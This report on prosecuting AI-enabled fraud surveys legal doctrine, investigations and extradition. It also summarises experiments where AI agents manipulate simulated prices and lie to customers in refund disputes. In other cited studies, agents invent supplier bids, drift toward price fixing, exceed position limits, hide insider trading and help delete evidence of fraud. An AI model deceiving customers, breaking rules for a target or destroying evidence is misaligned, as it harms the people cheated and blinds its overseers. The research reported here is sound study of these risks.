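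### Experiments on unprompted deception and manipulation

Trading software can learn to manipulate prices without anyone describing manipulation to it. In *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?*, Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo (2026) trained an agent purely to make money by trading one simulated asset. The agent had 21 steps and had to finish with no holdings, so it could expect a profit only by moving the price.

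This was possible because large orders in the simulation moved the price only slightly more than small ones. Suppose for simplicity that every order moves the price by one cent, whatever its size. A trader who buys 15 shares in 15 separate orders pushes the price up by 15 cents and pays an average of 7 cents per share above the starting price. The trader then sells the shares in three orders of five, which pushes the price down by only 3 cents, and receives an average of 14 cents per share above the starting price. Before trading costs, the profit is 15 × 7 cents, or $1.05.

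The agent found profitable strategies of this general kind when prices were moderately volatile, even with little training data. When prices were very volatile, neither the agent nor the conventional methods the researchers tried found any. The researchers deliberately built a market in which manipulation could be profitable, so the experiment doesn't show how often real markets offer the same opportunity.

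*The Agentic Regulator* (2025) summarizes earlier simulations with similar results for spoofing. In one, a trading program with a simple profit goal learned to spoof once it could place and cancel orders. In another, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as legitimate market making.

Programs can also learn not to compete. In 2025 the economists Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji reported that simulated AI traders learned to trade less aggressively and share higher profits without communicating. US law on price fixing requires an agreement, so this would probably be legal even if the traders were human.

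Language models have some knowledge of the rules and sometimes break them anyway. *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm* (Ling, Han and Wang, 2026) tested eight models that controlled simulated business decisions, such as placing trades and setting wages. In about a third of the 828 test cases, the model had a performance target and nobody asked or pressed it to do anything wrong. The models still broke a rule in 10.1% to 29.5% of their decisions in those cases. Many of these violations wouldn't be fraud, since the test also covered matters such as discrimination and privacy.

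The results on position limits, which cap how much of a risky asset a portfolio may hold, are the most important for proving intent. When given only a return target, two models exceeded the limit in 92% and 94% of cases. When a user explicitly asked for a breach, all eight models refused. So a dishonest fund manager might do better by setting an ambitious target and not mentioning the limit. That would also leave prosecutors without the incriminating instruction they would normally look for.

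Some rule-breaking is closer to a mistake. *TradeGauntlet* (Nandi, Bose and colleagues, 2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to act as a market maker in a simulated market and submit orders every minute for 12 minutes. In 10 of 30 sessions it traded with itself, because a new order matched one of its own earlier ones. Adding a one-sentence reminder about conduct reduced self-trading to 2 of 30 sessions. Automatic checks that rejected such orders eliminated it, but the model also completed about 15% less trading.

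On an exchange's records, those trades could look like wash trading. Nothing suggests that the model was trying to fake demand, though, and the same model refused all 240 times when the researchers asked it to devise trading strategies that would evade surveillance. The experiment is more useful for judging an operator's care, because leaving out a single sentence is harder to excuse if that sentence prevents most violations.

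The clearest evidence of unprompted lying by AI models comes from customer service. *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) tested 18 models on disputes over things like refunds, security deposits and insurance claims. The researchers first checked that a model could work out what the customer was owed, so a false answer was less likely to be a mistake. They then gave the model a business reason to deny the claim, without telling it to lie.

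GPT-5.5 never lied, and Claude Opus 4.8 almost never did. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lied in a little over half of the conversations. On average, the 18 models lied in about 25% of conversations, and in about 69% when the researchers explicitly told them to deceive. Many of the lies were invented company policies. A human employee who knowingly did this to keep customers' money could face a fraud charge.

Models can also combine several kinds of misconduct in one long task. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* describes a simulation by Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, in which Claude Opus 5 ran a vending machine business for a year. It finished with a record average of $11,182. It also made up supplier bids, broke agreements with rival agents and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds. At one point it noted that fixing prices might be illegal,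 then moved toward doing it.

Agents behaved much better in other experiments. In *CoffeeBench* (2026), agents running competing coffee businesses committed no misconduct when their only goal was to maximize profit. In *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace that fines agents for trading without required approvals, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 had no penalized violations, while MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines. So an operator's choice of model can make a big difference to how often its agents break the rules.

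These results don't show that the models formed criminal intent. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) makes this point about a well-known experiment in which GPT-4, playing an investment manager, traded on an insider tip and hid this from a fictional boss. The researchers had supplied the role and the goal, so the model may have been continuing a story. Whether the model had intent doesn't matter much in a criminal court, because courts look for intent in people.

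An operator's knowledge of results like these could matter. Someone who has read that a model lies in half of its refund disputes, and who gives it a target for reducing refunds without monitoring it, looks reckless. Recklessness might be enough under a civil rule, but wire fraud requires more, and a general statistic probably wouldn't establish willful blindness either. The operator would have to believe that this agent was probably lying, which usually takes a complaint or some other specific warning.

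The agent itself might destroy those warnings. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) put 16 models in a scenario where they were told to protect a company's profits and could help cover up fraud and violence. Twelve helped at least half of the time, seven of them every time, and four resisted. An operator whose agent deletes complaints may not know about them, and one who does know may be able to pretend otherwise.

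### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias coined the term "responsibility gap" in 2004 for harm caused by a learning machine whose maker couldn't predict or control its behavior. Krook applies the idea to crime. In one of his examples, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money" and it sets up an illegal pyramid scheme, hiring people online to do the physical work. The user didn't intend a crime, and the workers may not have known they were part of one.

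Krook examines five situations and asks whether the user, the AI agent, the developer and the hired workers would be liable in each. By his count, only one of the 20 answers is clear liability, ten depend on facts such as what the person knew, and nine are no liability. This tally overstates the gap because five of the nine concern the AI agent, which nobody expects to prosecute. A crime can also be punished even if some of the participants are innocent.

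Krook first proposes strict liability for users when an agent's risks are common knowledge, so that they would be liable without proof of intent or carelessness. He compares this to the UK's Animals Act 1971, which can make the keeper of a dog known to be dangerous liable for the harm it does. The comparison supports making users pay compensation, but the Act doesn't make keepers criminals. Krook also concedes that an agent may show no sign of danger before it first causes harm.

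American courts usually assume that a crime requires a guilty mind, but there are exceptions. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of John Park, the president of a supermarket chain, over rats in a company warehouse. Prosecutors had to show that he had the authority to fix the problem, not that he intended it. His fine was $250. A similar minor offense for operators who fail to supervise their AI agents seems defensible, but it would be unfair to impose long prison sentences without proof of intent.

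Blycha and colleagues object that strict liability would discourage people from using agents at all if companies have no way to limit, record and insure against what their agents do. Courts would also struggle to trace an agent's action back to the right company. Blycha and colleagues want agents to be registered to identifiable people or companies, so that a court would know who was responsible.

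Krook would also make it an offense to knowingly bypass an AI system's safeguards. That fits criminal law better, because the user does something deliberate. He acknowledges that it could catch researchers who get around safeguards for legitimate reasons. It also wouldn't cover the car dealer, who gave her agent an ordinary sales target and didn't bypass any safeguards.

For developers, Krook suggests looking for a company's state of mind in its systems and policies, as Australian courts have begun to do. In 2024 Australia's High Court ruled against a training college that had removed safeguards against enrolling unsuitable students and then profited from the enrollments. That was a civil case, but prosecutors could make a similar argument about an AI company that removed safety checks to release a product sooner. Krook also favors strict liability, like that for hazardous chemicals, for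 developers whose agents create risks to society as a whole. He partly accepts the objection that developers, after years of work, still can't stop every determined user from getting around their safeguards.

Krook rejects punishing the AI itself, since a user could simply open a new account and start again.

*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) instead proposes using an AI system's design as evidence about the people behind it. Courts would treat its goals as a stand-in for intent, its ability to predict consequences as a stand-in for foresight, and its safety measures as a stand-in for reasonable care. A diagram of who influenced what would then help divide responsibility among developers, the companies that use the system and individual users. In the dealer's case, a court would look at the 30-day sales target, whether the agent could tell that an honest answer would lower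 the price, and whether anyone had made it check the repair records.

This would be useful in a civil case about carelessness, and it resembles how prosecutors used Coscia's code. But the dealer never specified the lie, so the agent's decision to tell it is much weaker evidence of what she wanted. The framework can't replace proof of her intent in a fraud trial. Mukherjee and Chang test the framework on case studies from tort, civil rights, constitutional and antitrust law, where intent often matters less.

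Others think existing law is adequate. Cohen and colleagues argue that the CFAA could support liability for the July intrusions whether one blames a rogue AI or human overconfidence. AI-scaled schemes offer a broader reason to agree, because somebody has to receive the money. A scheme that cheats thousands of people produces complaints, refund demands and questions from banks, and the operator then has to decide whether to continue. Smith received his first warning in 2018, and much of the evidence against him came from how he responded. If prosecutors can prove what an owner did after learning that an agent was lying, they often don't need to know why it started.

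That argument is weaker for harm that happens quickly. OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's systems and carried out thousands of actions within two days, which left little time for anyone to learn of the intrusion and let it continue. A trading agent could manipulate a price and close its position in minutes. Prosecutors would then have to rely on what the operator knew beforehand.

As more incidents become public, operators will find it harder to say they had no warning. Blycha and colleagues argue that in negligence law a person only has to foresee the general kind of harm, so an agent's unpredictability is itself part of the foreseeable risk. That makes it easier for victims to win compensation, but it doesn't make a careless operator guilty of fraud.

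## Identifying the people responsible

The car dealer with the lying agent would be easy to find, because her buyers know the name of her company. But many people who run AI-scaled schemes use false names and other people's internet connections. Prosecutors have to work out who ran the software, and then whether anyone who supplied the songs, voices, servers or models is guilty too.

### From a program to a person

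Investigators usually begin with something the software left behind, such as an IP address in a victim's records. In the United States, a subpoena to the internet provider or hosting company can produce the customer's name, connection times and method of payment. Investigators generally need a search warrant from a judge to read the customer's emails. They follow the records from one company to the next until they identify a person.

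| Case | Evidence about the software | Evidence about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Smith | Bots running on rented cloud computers | Emails adding up his bot accounts and income |
| Zhukov | IP addresses on his drive that matched White Ops' list | Google's payment data and his own messages |
| Gasperini | Leased control servers and a test copy of the virus | Websites in his name and an advertising contract |
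| Coscia | Code that cancelled large orders | The programmer's testimony about his instructions |

Payment records are especially useful because anyone who wants the money eventually has to collect it. The case against Gasperini was weakest on payments, and the jury acquitted him of every charge that involved money.

An account in someone's name doesn't prove that they used it. In 2014 the Second Circuit overturned a conviction for supplying a forged birth certificate. Prosecutors had connected the defendant to an email address partly through a social media page with his name and photograph, but had not shown that he created the page. The same problem arises with cloud accounts, which anyone with a stolen password can use.

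### What automation removes

Coscia needed a programmer, who later testified against him. A coding agent could now write similar programs, so prosecutors would not have that witness. Smith bought songs from a company and exchanged emails with its chief executive. Someone copying him today could use an ordinary subscription to a song generator and never write to anybody. A person who works alone has no accomplice who might plead guilty and cooperate.

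Automation creates some new evidence, however. When a person asks an online chatbot for help with a fraud, the company that runs it may keep a record of the conversation, which investigators can get with a warrant. In February 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled that attorney-client privilege did not protect a fraud defendant's conversations with an AI chatbot about his case. Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer leaves no such record with a company, but police may still find the prompts if they seize the computer.

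Blycha and colleagues point out that current technical standards can confirm that an AI agent exists and has permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose a register of agents, which would help after an accident involving an honest company. Criminals would not register, though websites could refuse to deal with unregistered agents.

### SocksEscort's borrowed addresses

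Someone running thousands of bots needs their traffic to appear to come from different households. Zhukov forged the registration of his IP addresses, and the 3ve group infected home computers. A fraudster can now pay a residential proxy service to route traffic through ordinary home internet connections.

On March 11, 2026, police and prosecutors in several countries shut down one such service, SocksEscort, which had infected home and small business routers with malware and sold access to them. According to the Justice Department's *Authorities Dismantle Global Malicious Proxy Service that Deployed Malware*, the service had offered access to about 369,000 IP addresses since the summer of 2020. In February 2026, its application listed about 8,000 infected routers, 2,500 of them in the United States.

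Suppose a fraudster abroad wants to break into a New Yorker's cryptocurrency account. He pays a proxy service for access to an infected router in Queens and logs in through it, so the login appears to come from a New York home. When investigators trace the IP address, they reach a family that has done nothing wrong. To get further, they need records from the proxy service or whoever handled its payments.

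The Justice Department's examples of victims include a New York customer of a cryptocurrency exchange who lost $1 million and a Pennsylvania manufacturer that lost $700,000. The proxy addresses used to disguise the fraud cost far less. CyberScoop's *Authorities takedown global proxy network SocksEscort* reports that SocksEscort took in $5.8 million from its customers, which is about $16 for each address it ever offered.

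The Paris prosecutor's office (2026) says it opened its inquiry in June 2024, after American authorities reported that some of the servers were in France. The operation came 21 months later and also targeted Bitsidy, a payment service. Authorities seized 34 domains and 23 servers and froze about $3.5 million in cryptocurrency, according to Help Net Security's *Authorities dismantle SocksEscort proxy network behind millions in fraud*. The Justice Department named no defendants when it announced the operation. Investigators might be able to identify some of the customers from the servers and payment records. That could matter more than the shutdown, because other proxy networks sell the same service.

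Seizing SocksEscort's domains was legally simple because its operators had hacked the routers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Light Is Blinking Red* (2026) describes a larger network, run by the Chinese company IPIDEA, that Google disrupted in January 2026. Some proxy companies say that device owners agreed to share their connections, often in the terms of a free app. If they did, prosecutors would have to show that the company knowingly helped fraudsters.

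### How many reports lead to a prosecution?

In 2025 the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received 1,008,597 complaints reporting $20.877 billion in losses, 26% more than the year before, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Online fraud made up about 85% of the losses.

The FBI also reported 22,364 complaints that mention AI, or 2.2% of the total, with losses of $893 million. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that. Calls imitating a relative in distress, the best-known use of cloned voices, accounted for just over $5 million.

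These figures depend on what victims noticed or suspected, because the FBI applies the label whenever a report refers to AI. Some victims will mistake a human impersonator for AI, and many others will not realize that software wrote the messages they received. Only 803 of 191,561 phishing complaints mentioned AI. TechTarget's *The prosecution gap* reports that KnowBe4, a company that sells training against phishing, found AI-generated elements in about 86% of phishing emails. KnowBe4 has a commercial interest in a high number, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Fake streams and clicks probably rarely appear in the FBI's data, since a songwriter who loses a few dollars to bots never finds out.

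Estimates of the full cost of scams vary widely. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) estimates from a survey that scams cost American adults $68 billion in 2025. The House Financial Services Committee (2026) cites an estimate of $196 billion that allows for unreported fraud. The GAO's *Consumer Protection* (2026), testimony from Congress's audit office, explains that the government has no single estimate, partly because federal agencies have never agreed on a definition of a scam.

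The Consumer Federation of America (2026), an advocacy group, estimates that Americans lost $148.2 billion to all online scams and crimes, $80.7 billion to those involving cryptocurrency and $6.3 billion to AI-enabled fraud, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). Each figure is about seven times the FBI's, so the group seems to have multiplied the FBI's figures by a constant to allow for unreported crime. If so, the $6.3 billion isn't an independent measurement of AI fraud, and it probably overlaps with the total, because the FBI attaches the AI label to complaints already counted under another crime.

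The best-known estimate of how rarely offenders are caught dates from 2018. *To Catch a Hacker*, by Eoyang, Peters and colleagues, found that American police and federal agents made about 900 arrests for computer crime in 2016, or about 0.3% of the 298,728 complaints that the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center received that year. Allowing for the roughly five in six victims who don't report, they suggested a rate of 0.05%. The FBI recorded only nine convictions in 2016 from cases it had developed from the center's complaints.

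The percentage is rough because the arrests were mostly for hacking, while the complaints covered every kind of internet crime, including sellers who never shipped the goods. If police arrested an online seller for ordinary theft or fraud, that arrest would not have been counted.

Newer figures also give a rate below 1%. TRAC's count of wire fraud prosecutions for the first half of fiscal 2026 works out to about 2,900 a year. The FBI received 452,868 complaints of online fraud in 2025, or roughly 150 for every prosecution. The prosecution count includes wire fraud committed offline and leaves out state cases, so the rate is only a rough guide.

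Hacking cases are rarer. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Cyber Technology in Federal Crime* (2024) counted 525 people sentenced from fiscal 2014 through 2021 for federal offenses in which they used hacking techniques, about 66 a year.

A low ratio of arrests to complaints doesn't mean that nearly all offenders escape. If 20 people caused 10,000 complaints and police arrested all 20, the ratio would be 0.2%. The ratio also doesn't show why cases fail, and no public dataset appears to follow complaints through to their outcomes or record whether defendants used AI. A victim's report to the FBI may be one of thousands that eventually support a single indictment, or the victim may never hear anything more.

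### Lawsuits against unknown people

Companies can go to court before anyone knows who attacked them. In the United States, they can sue "John Does", placeholders for defendants whose names they hope to learn. A judge can then:

1. issue a temporary order without warning the defendants, usually for up to 14 days, so that they can't move their servers first;
2. order domain registries and hosting companies to disable websites or hand them over;
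3. allow early subpoenas to companies that may know who the defendants are;
4. let the plaintiff notify the defendants by email or on a website;
5. decide the case against them by default if they don't respond.

In December 2024 Microsoft used this procedure against ten unnamed people in a federal court in Virginia. It alleged that they had used stolen customer credentials to get into its AI services, bypassed the safety filters and sold access to others. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Members of the group then speculated online about who the John Does were, and some emailed Microsoft's lawyers blaming other members. In February 2025 the company named four men, in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It said it had also identified two people in the United States but was withholding their names to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

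Google sued 25 unnamed people in November 2025 over Lighthouse, a subscription kit for sending fake delivery and road toll messages and building the websites they link to. Within days, Google said the service had shut down. Such a shutdown protects people quickly, but the developers keep their skills and can sell another kit under a new name.

These suits are effective for stopping schemes and sometimes for identifying the people behind them, but a civil court can't imprison anyone for fraud. Prosecutors can also act against property before they find its owner, as they did with SocksEscort's domains. Banks and police can sometimes stop the money without knowing who is taking it. In 2025 an FBI team froze $679 million after quick reports from victims, according to TechTarget. But an arrest warrant needs a name or a description that identifies someone with reasonable certainty.

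### What must a supplier know?

A person who helps commit a federal crime can face the same punishment as the person who carries it out. The Supreme Court explained in *Rosemond v. United States* (2014) that an accomplice must act to further the crime and intend to help it happen, knowing in advance what the crime is. Conspiracy requires an agreement. A supplier's knowledge matters for both aiding and conspiracy, but it isn't always enough to convict.

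Two Supreme Court cases help show when a supplier becomes part of its customers' conspiracy. In *United States v. Falcone* (1940), the Court refused to treat businesses that sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers as members of the distillers' conspiracy just because they knew how customers would use the goods. In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), it upheld the conviction of a drug company that had sold a small-town doctor thousands of morphine tablets a month, far more than his patients could have needed. Morphine is dangerous and restricted, and the company had encouraged him to buy in bulk, so jurors could infer that the company wanted the illegal trade to continue.

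The Court reasoned similarly in 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's lawsuit against American gun manufacturers. Mexico had argued that the companies knew some dealers were supplying traffickers. The justices held that failing to stop those dealers did not make the manufacturers accomplices.

Applied to AI-scaled schemes, the cases suggest something like this:

| What the supplier knows and does | Likely position in US criminal law | Example |
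|---|---|---|
| Knows nothing about the fraud | Not guilty | The magician who recorded the fake Biden, if his account is true |
| Knows that some unidentified customers are dishonest | Not guilty without more | A general voice-cloning service |
| Knows that one customer is committing fraud and keeps supplying them on normal terms | Uncertain; jurors may infer intent from the quantity and type of goods | A song generator that a platform has warned about a customer |
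| Designs the service for criminals, advertises to them or shares their takings | Probably guilty | A host that sells protection from police |

Willful blindness can count as knowledge, so a supplier who suspects a customer gets little protection from deliberately not checking. But prosecutors would still have to prove that the supplier meant to help.

### The song supplier and Media Land

In Smith's indictment, prosecutors call the chief executive of the AI music company a co-conspirator but give no name. The Justice Department normally avoids naming people it hasn't charged, because they have no trial in which to clear their names. Neither the chief executive nor the music promoter, another alleged co-conspirator, appears to have been publicly charged. Yet Smith pleaded guilty to conspiracy, so at least one other person must have taken part.

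Supplying hundreds of thousands of songs isn't a crime, and a company could sell that many as background music. The company's agreed share of the streaming revenue would be stronger evidence than the number of songs, because it gave the company a reason to want more streams. Prosecutors would still need to show that the chief executive knew bots were playing them. If they could, both suppliers might be liable for Smith's wire fraud, since conspirators are generally responsible for foreseeable crimes their partners commit to carry out the plan.

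The case against Media Land, a hosting company in St. Petersburg, has clearer evidence of knowledge. In July 2026, federal prosecutors in Ohio unsealed a December 2024 indictment against three Russians, Media Land and a related company, ML.Cloud. The charges include wire fraud and conspiracy to commit and assist computer fraud, according to the Justice Department's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. Prosecutors say criminal groups used the companies' servers to attack 42 victims in 21 states, causing more than $62 million in losses.

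Ordinary hosting companies also rent servers to criminals without knowing it, as the companies that rented servers to Zhukov presumably did. Prosecutors say Media Land was different because it offered "bulletproof" hosting, which helped customers avoid detection by police. One defendant, Alexander Volosovik, allegedly advertised on criminal forums and promoted features useful to cybercriminals. If prosecutors prove that, Media Land would struggle to argue that it sold a neutral service that some customers misused. No court has tested the allegations.

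The same reasoning would apply to a seller of AI models. In 2023 someone advertised WormGPT, a chatbot without the usual safety limits, on a hacking forum as a tool for writing fraudulent emails. A company that sells a general chatbot to millions of people is much closer to the gun manufacturers, even if it knows that some of them will use it to write scam messages. Removing a safety filter is legal in itself, but doing it at the request of a customer who has explained the fraud would be strong evidence of intent.

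Britain has offenses aimed more directly at suppliers. Section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006 criminalizes making or supplying an article, including software, knowing that it is designed or adapted for use in fraud. A separate law covers anyone who assists an offense believing that it will be committed, even if they don't want it to happen. In April 2025 a court in Manchester sentenced Zak Coyne to eight and a half years in prison for offenses of both kinds and for transferring criminal money. He had created LabHost, a subscription service that let criminals build fake bank websites. An American prosecutor could probably have convicted him as an accomplice, but would have had to prove more about his purpose.

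### Platforms and banks

Social media companies and advertising networks earn money from scams that run on their services. In the United States, section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from many civil claims over what users post, but not from federal criminal charges. The main obstacle to prosecuting them is proving intent.

Google's dealings with online pharmacies show how far a platform can go before prosecutors step in. In 2011 it avoided prosecution by agreeing to forfeit $500 million for allowing Canadian pharmacies to advertise prescription drugs illegally to Americans. The government said that Google had known about this for years and that its staff had helped some of the pharmacies with their advertisements.

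In December 2025 the US Virgin Islands sued Meta, alleging that it knowingly profited from scam advertisements. The Consumer Federation of America supports stronger duties for platforms and points to the SCAM Act, a bill in Congress that would require them to verify advertisers. Verification would give investigators a name to start with, even when the platform has done nothing wrong. Criminals would probably respond by paying real people to lend their identities.

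British law also gives victims a way to recover money without identifying the scammer. Since October 2024, banks have generally had to repay people who were tricked into sending a payment, up to £85,000, and the sending and receiving banks split the cost. The rule covers only payments within the UK.

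## Reaching schemes and defendants abroad

Identifying a fraudster is of limited use if he lives in a country that won't extradite him. The indictment over the Methbot and 3ve ad frauds named eight men, and American courts have convicted three of them.

When a scheme crosses a border, prosecutors must determine whether the statute covers what happened abroad, which American court may hold the trial, and whether anyone can bring the defendant there. If the scheme cheats people in the United States, the first two questions are usually easy to answer, and the hard part is getting custody of the defendant.

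### Where a wire fraud takes place

American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly indicated otherwise, partly to avoid clashes with other countries' laws. If Congress gave no clear indication, a judge identifies the statute's "focus", the conduct Congress was mainly concerned with, and checks whether that conduct happened in the United States. The Supreme Court introduced this test in 2010 in *Morrison v. National Australia Bank*, a securities fraud case.

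The wire fraud statute mentions "foreign commerce", and courts have disagreed about whether that is clear enough to apply the statute abroad. O'Sullivan argues in *Morrison's Flawed "Focus" Test* that it isn't. If that is right, the statute's reach abroad depends on its "focus", which could be either the fraudulent scheme or the electronic message (the "wire") used to carry it out.

Whether a court focuses on the scheme or the messages can decide a case. In several civil suits over the manipulation of LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate, New York judges focused on the scheme and dismissed the wire fraud claims because traders had run it from abroad, even though some messages had passed through American servers. In 2015, in *United States v. Hayes*, another judge in the same federal district focused on the messages and refused to dismiss a criminal charge against Roger Darin, a foreign trader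 at a foreign bank. O'Sullivan considers the facts of the civil and criminal cases indistinguishable.

Six federal appeals courts now treat the message as the focus, but they disagree on how important it must be. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, requires it to be "essential, rather than merely incidental" to the scheme. In 2019 the court allowed a Chilean heir to sue a cousin over money taken from New York bank accounts, because the transfers out of those accounts were essential to the alleged theft. A year later the court upheld the conviction of Juan Ángel Napout, a Paraguayan soccer official who had received bribes from American accounts.

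The Fourth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits, which cover much of the South and Midwest, seem to require only that a message started or ended in the United States. The First and Ninth Circuits have mentioned the stricter test without clearly adopting it.

Suppose that a man in Romania uses a cloned voice to trick companies into sending him money:

| Facts | Second Circuit | Fourth, Sixth and Eleventh Circuits |
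|---|---|---|
| He calls an accountant in Ohio, who sends the money | Covered | Covered |
| He calls an accountant in France, using voice software on servers he rents in Virginia | Unclear | Probably covered |
| He calls an accountant in France, and the payment passes briefly through a New York bank | Probably not covered | Possibly covered |
| He calls an accountant in France, and nothing passes through the United States | Not covered | Not covered |

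The New York bank example resembles a real case. The US government tried to seize assets linked to a $230 million fraud on the Russian treasury, relying on a single transfer through New York between foreign shell companies. A judge there decided the transfer was too minor to make the scheme domestic. O'Sullivan thinks it might have been enough in the Fourth, Sixth or Eleventh Circuit.

No court appears to have decided a case like the one with the Virginia servers. Prosecutors could argue that the fake voice was the deception, so the computers that produced it were essential. The defense could reply that the same software would have worked on a server in Germany. The question may come up more often as people abroad use AI services that run on American computers to cheat victims in other countries.

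O'Sullivan objects that focusing on the message makes criminal liability a matter of chance. Neither a fraudster nor a victim chooses the route their data takes, and an email between two Americans can travel through France without either of them knowing. This is a strong objection to prosecuting someone over a payment that happened to pass through New York, but a much weaker one to prosecuting people who deliberately rent American computers, as Zhukov did in Dallas.

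### Gasperini's two challenges

Fabio Gasperini, the Italian who infected storage computers and used them to click on ads, challenged the reach of both statutes. Before his trial, he argued that American wire fraud law couldn't apply to what he did in Italy.

According to Orrick's *Criminal Violation of Wire Fraud and "Computer Intrusion" Statutes* (2017), the trial judge in Gasperini's case agreed that the wire fraud statute applies only domestically but refused to dismiss the charge. The judge chose the more cautious approach, treating the scheme as the statute's focus and requiring the scheme's American elements to be "substantial" and "integral to the fraud". Prosecutors alleged that Gasperini had leased a server in the United States and that it had infected more than 800 American computers. The judge found these allegations sufficient, even though Gasperini lived in Rome.

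The jury acquitted Gasperini of wire fraud, so his appeal concerned only his misdemeanor conviction for breaking into computers. He argued that the CFAA doesn't apply abroad and that his click scheme had targeted an Italian company. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit answered that the offense consists of entering computers and taking information from them. Gasperini had done that to nearly 2,000 machines in the United States, so the case was domestic regardless of where the advertising money came from.

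The evidence on this point had looked weak at trial. Two government experts first found that the relevant ports (the numbered channels through which a computer accepts connections) were closed on the American machines they examined, which would have kept the virus out. They then realized that they had been connecting incorrectly and that the ports were open.

The appeal judges also saw a "strong argument" that the CFAA applies abroad, though they didn't need to decide. Congress extended the law to computers used in "foreign commerce" in 1996, and in 2001 it explicitly included computers outside the United States whose use affects American commerce or communications. American prosecutors could therefore charge someone in Rome with breaking into a computer in Brazil that processes payments for American shoppers. The law probably wouldn't cover hacking a Brazilian bakery with no American customers.

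The CFAA reaches further abroad than the wire fraud statute, but only when someone breaks into a computer. Callers who use cloned voices and people who run streaming bots usually don't do that.

### Which American court

A federal trial normally has to take place in a district where part of the crime happened. Prosecutors can bring a wire fraud case either where the message was sent or where it was received. They tried Gasperini in the Eastern District of New York because 200 of the computers he entered were there. If a crime took place entirely abroad, the trial is generally held in the district where the defendant is arrested or first brought into the country.

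Venue is easy to establish when a scheme has victims across the country, but prosecutors can still bring charges in the wrong district, as they did with the commodities charges against Avraham Eisenberg.

### Bringing the defendant to court

A federal criminal trial can't begin without the defendant, so prosecutors have to wait until he comes to the United States or another country sends him.

Extradition usually depends on a treaty, and most treaties require that the conduct be a crime in both countries. Fraud meets this requirement almost everywhere. Under many American treaties, courts also disregard the wire fraud statute's requirement of an interstate message, which is there mainly because Congress needs a link to commerce to legislate. A new offense defined by the use of AI might be harder to match with foreign law, although courts generally look at the conduct rather than the name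 of the crime.

Many countries, including Russia and China, refuse to extradite their own citizens. That is why it matters so much where a defendant happens to be:

| Defendant | Where police arrested him | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Aleksandr Zhukov (Methbot) | Bulgaria | Extradited; convicted by a jury |
| Sergey Ovsyannikov (3ve) | Malaysia | Extradited; pleaded guilty |
| Yevgeniy Timchenko (3ve) | Estonia | Extradited; pleaded guilty |
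| Five others charged over Methbot and 3ve | No known arrest | No trial |
| Fabio Gasperini | Netherlands | Extradited; convicted of a misdemeanor |
| Aleksei Andriunin (Gotbit) | Portugal | Extradited; pleaded guilty |
| Chen Zhi (Prince Group) | Cambodia | Sent to China |

When prosecutors announced the Methbot and 3ve charges in November 2018, a Google manager told AdExchanger that the risk of arrest and extradition would make fraudsters more cautious. But the three defendants police caught were all outside their own countries. Zhukov is Russian, and Ovsyannikov and Timchenko are from Kazakhstan. Police don't appear to have arrested any of the other five defendants in the eight years since.

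Investigators sometimes persuade a suspect to travel. In 2000 the FBI invited two Russian hackers, Aleksey Ivanov and Vasily Gorshkov, to Seattle for job interviews at a fake security company. Agents watched them demonstrate their skills, arrested them, and used passwords recorded during the demonstration to copy evidence from their computers in Russia. Russia's security service opened a hacking case against one of the FBI agents over the copying. A Connecticut judge later rejected Ivanov's argument that American law didn't apply to someone using a computer in Russia.

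### Chen Zhi and the bitcoin

In parts of Southeast Asia, criminal groups hold workers in guarded compounds and force them to run scams. In a typical scam, called "pig butchering", the scammer spends weeks or months befriending a stranger online, then persuades them to invest in a fake cryptocurrency business.

In October 2025 the US Department of Justice announced charges of conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering against Chen Zhi, chairman of the Prince Group, a Cambodian conglomerate. Prosecutors in Brooklyn accused him of directing compounds used to steal billions of dollars from people around the world. Chen was at large at the time.

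The alleged scheme depended partly on automation. Prosecutors described two facilities in which 1,250 phones controlled about 76,000 accounts on a social media platform. They also alleged that a group in Brooklyn and Queens had moved more than $18 million from over 250 victims. That clear link to the United States probably settles both the statute's reach and the venue.

Chen has not been brought to Brooklyn to face the charges. *Crypto Fraud Tycoon Detained* (Oramas, 2026) reports that Cambodia revoked his citizenship, arrested him and transferred him to China in January 2026 after a joint investigation. The United States has no extradition treaty with Cambodia or China. A Chinese court may still punish him, but American prosecutors have no say in the charges there, and American victims have little chance of being heard.

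On the day prosecutors announced the charges, they also asked the court for about 127,271 bitcoin, then worth roughly $15 billion. The complaint from the US Department of Justice (2025) names the bitcoin itself as the defendant because this is civil forfeiture, in which the government sues property instead of a person. The government has to show that the property is more likely than not connected to a crime, and anyone who claims to own it can make that claim in court. The case doesn't require a conviction, so it can go ahead even if the person charged is missing.

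A court can bar a fugitive from contesting a forfeiture while he stays away to avoid prosecution. That rule doesn't apply to someone in custody abroad for crimes committed there, so Chen's arrest may have made it easier for him to claim the bitcoin.

ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the Justice Department won't explain how or when it obtained the coins. The Chinese government has accused the United States of stealing them by hacking. The Prince Group argues that the lack of detail shows the case is weak, and the victims' lawyers say more information would help their clients claim a share. ICIJ also found apparent irregularities in the indictment. None of this shows that Chen is innocent, but a court will need evidence tying these particular coins to the fraud, and how the government obtained them may affect what it can prove.

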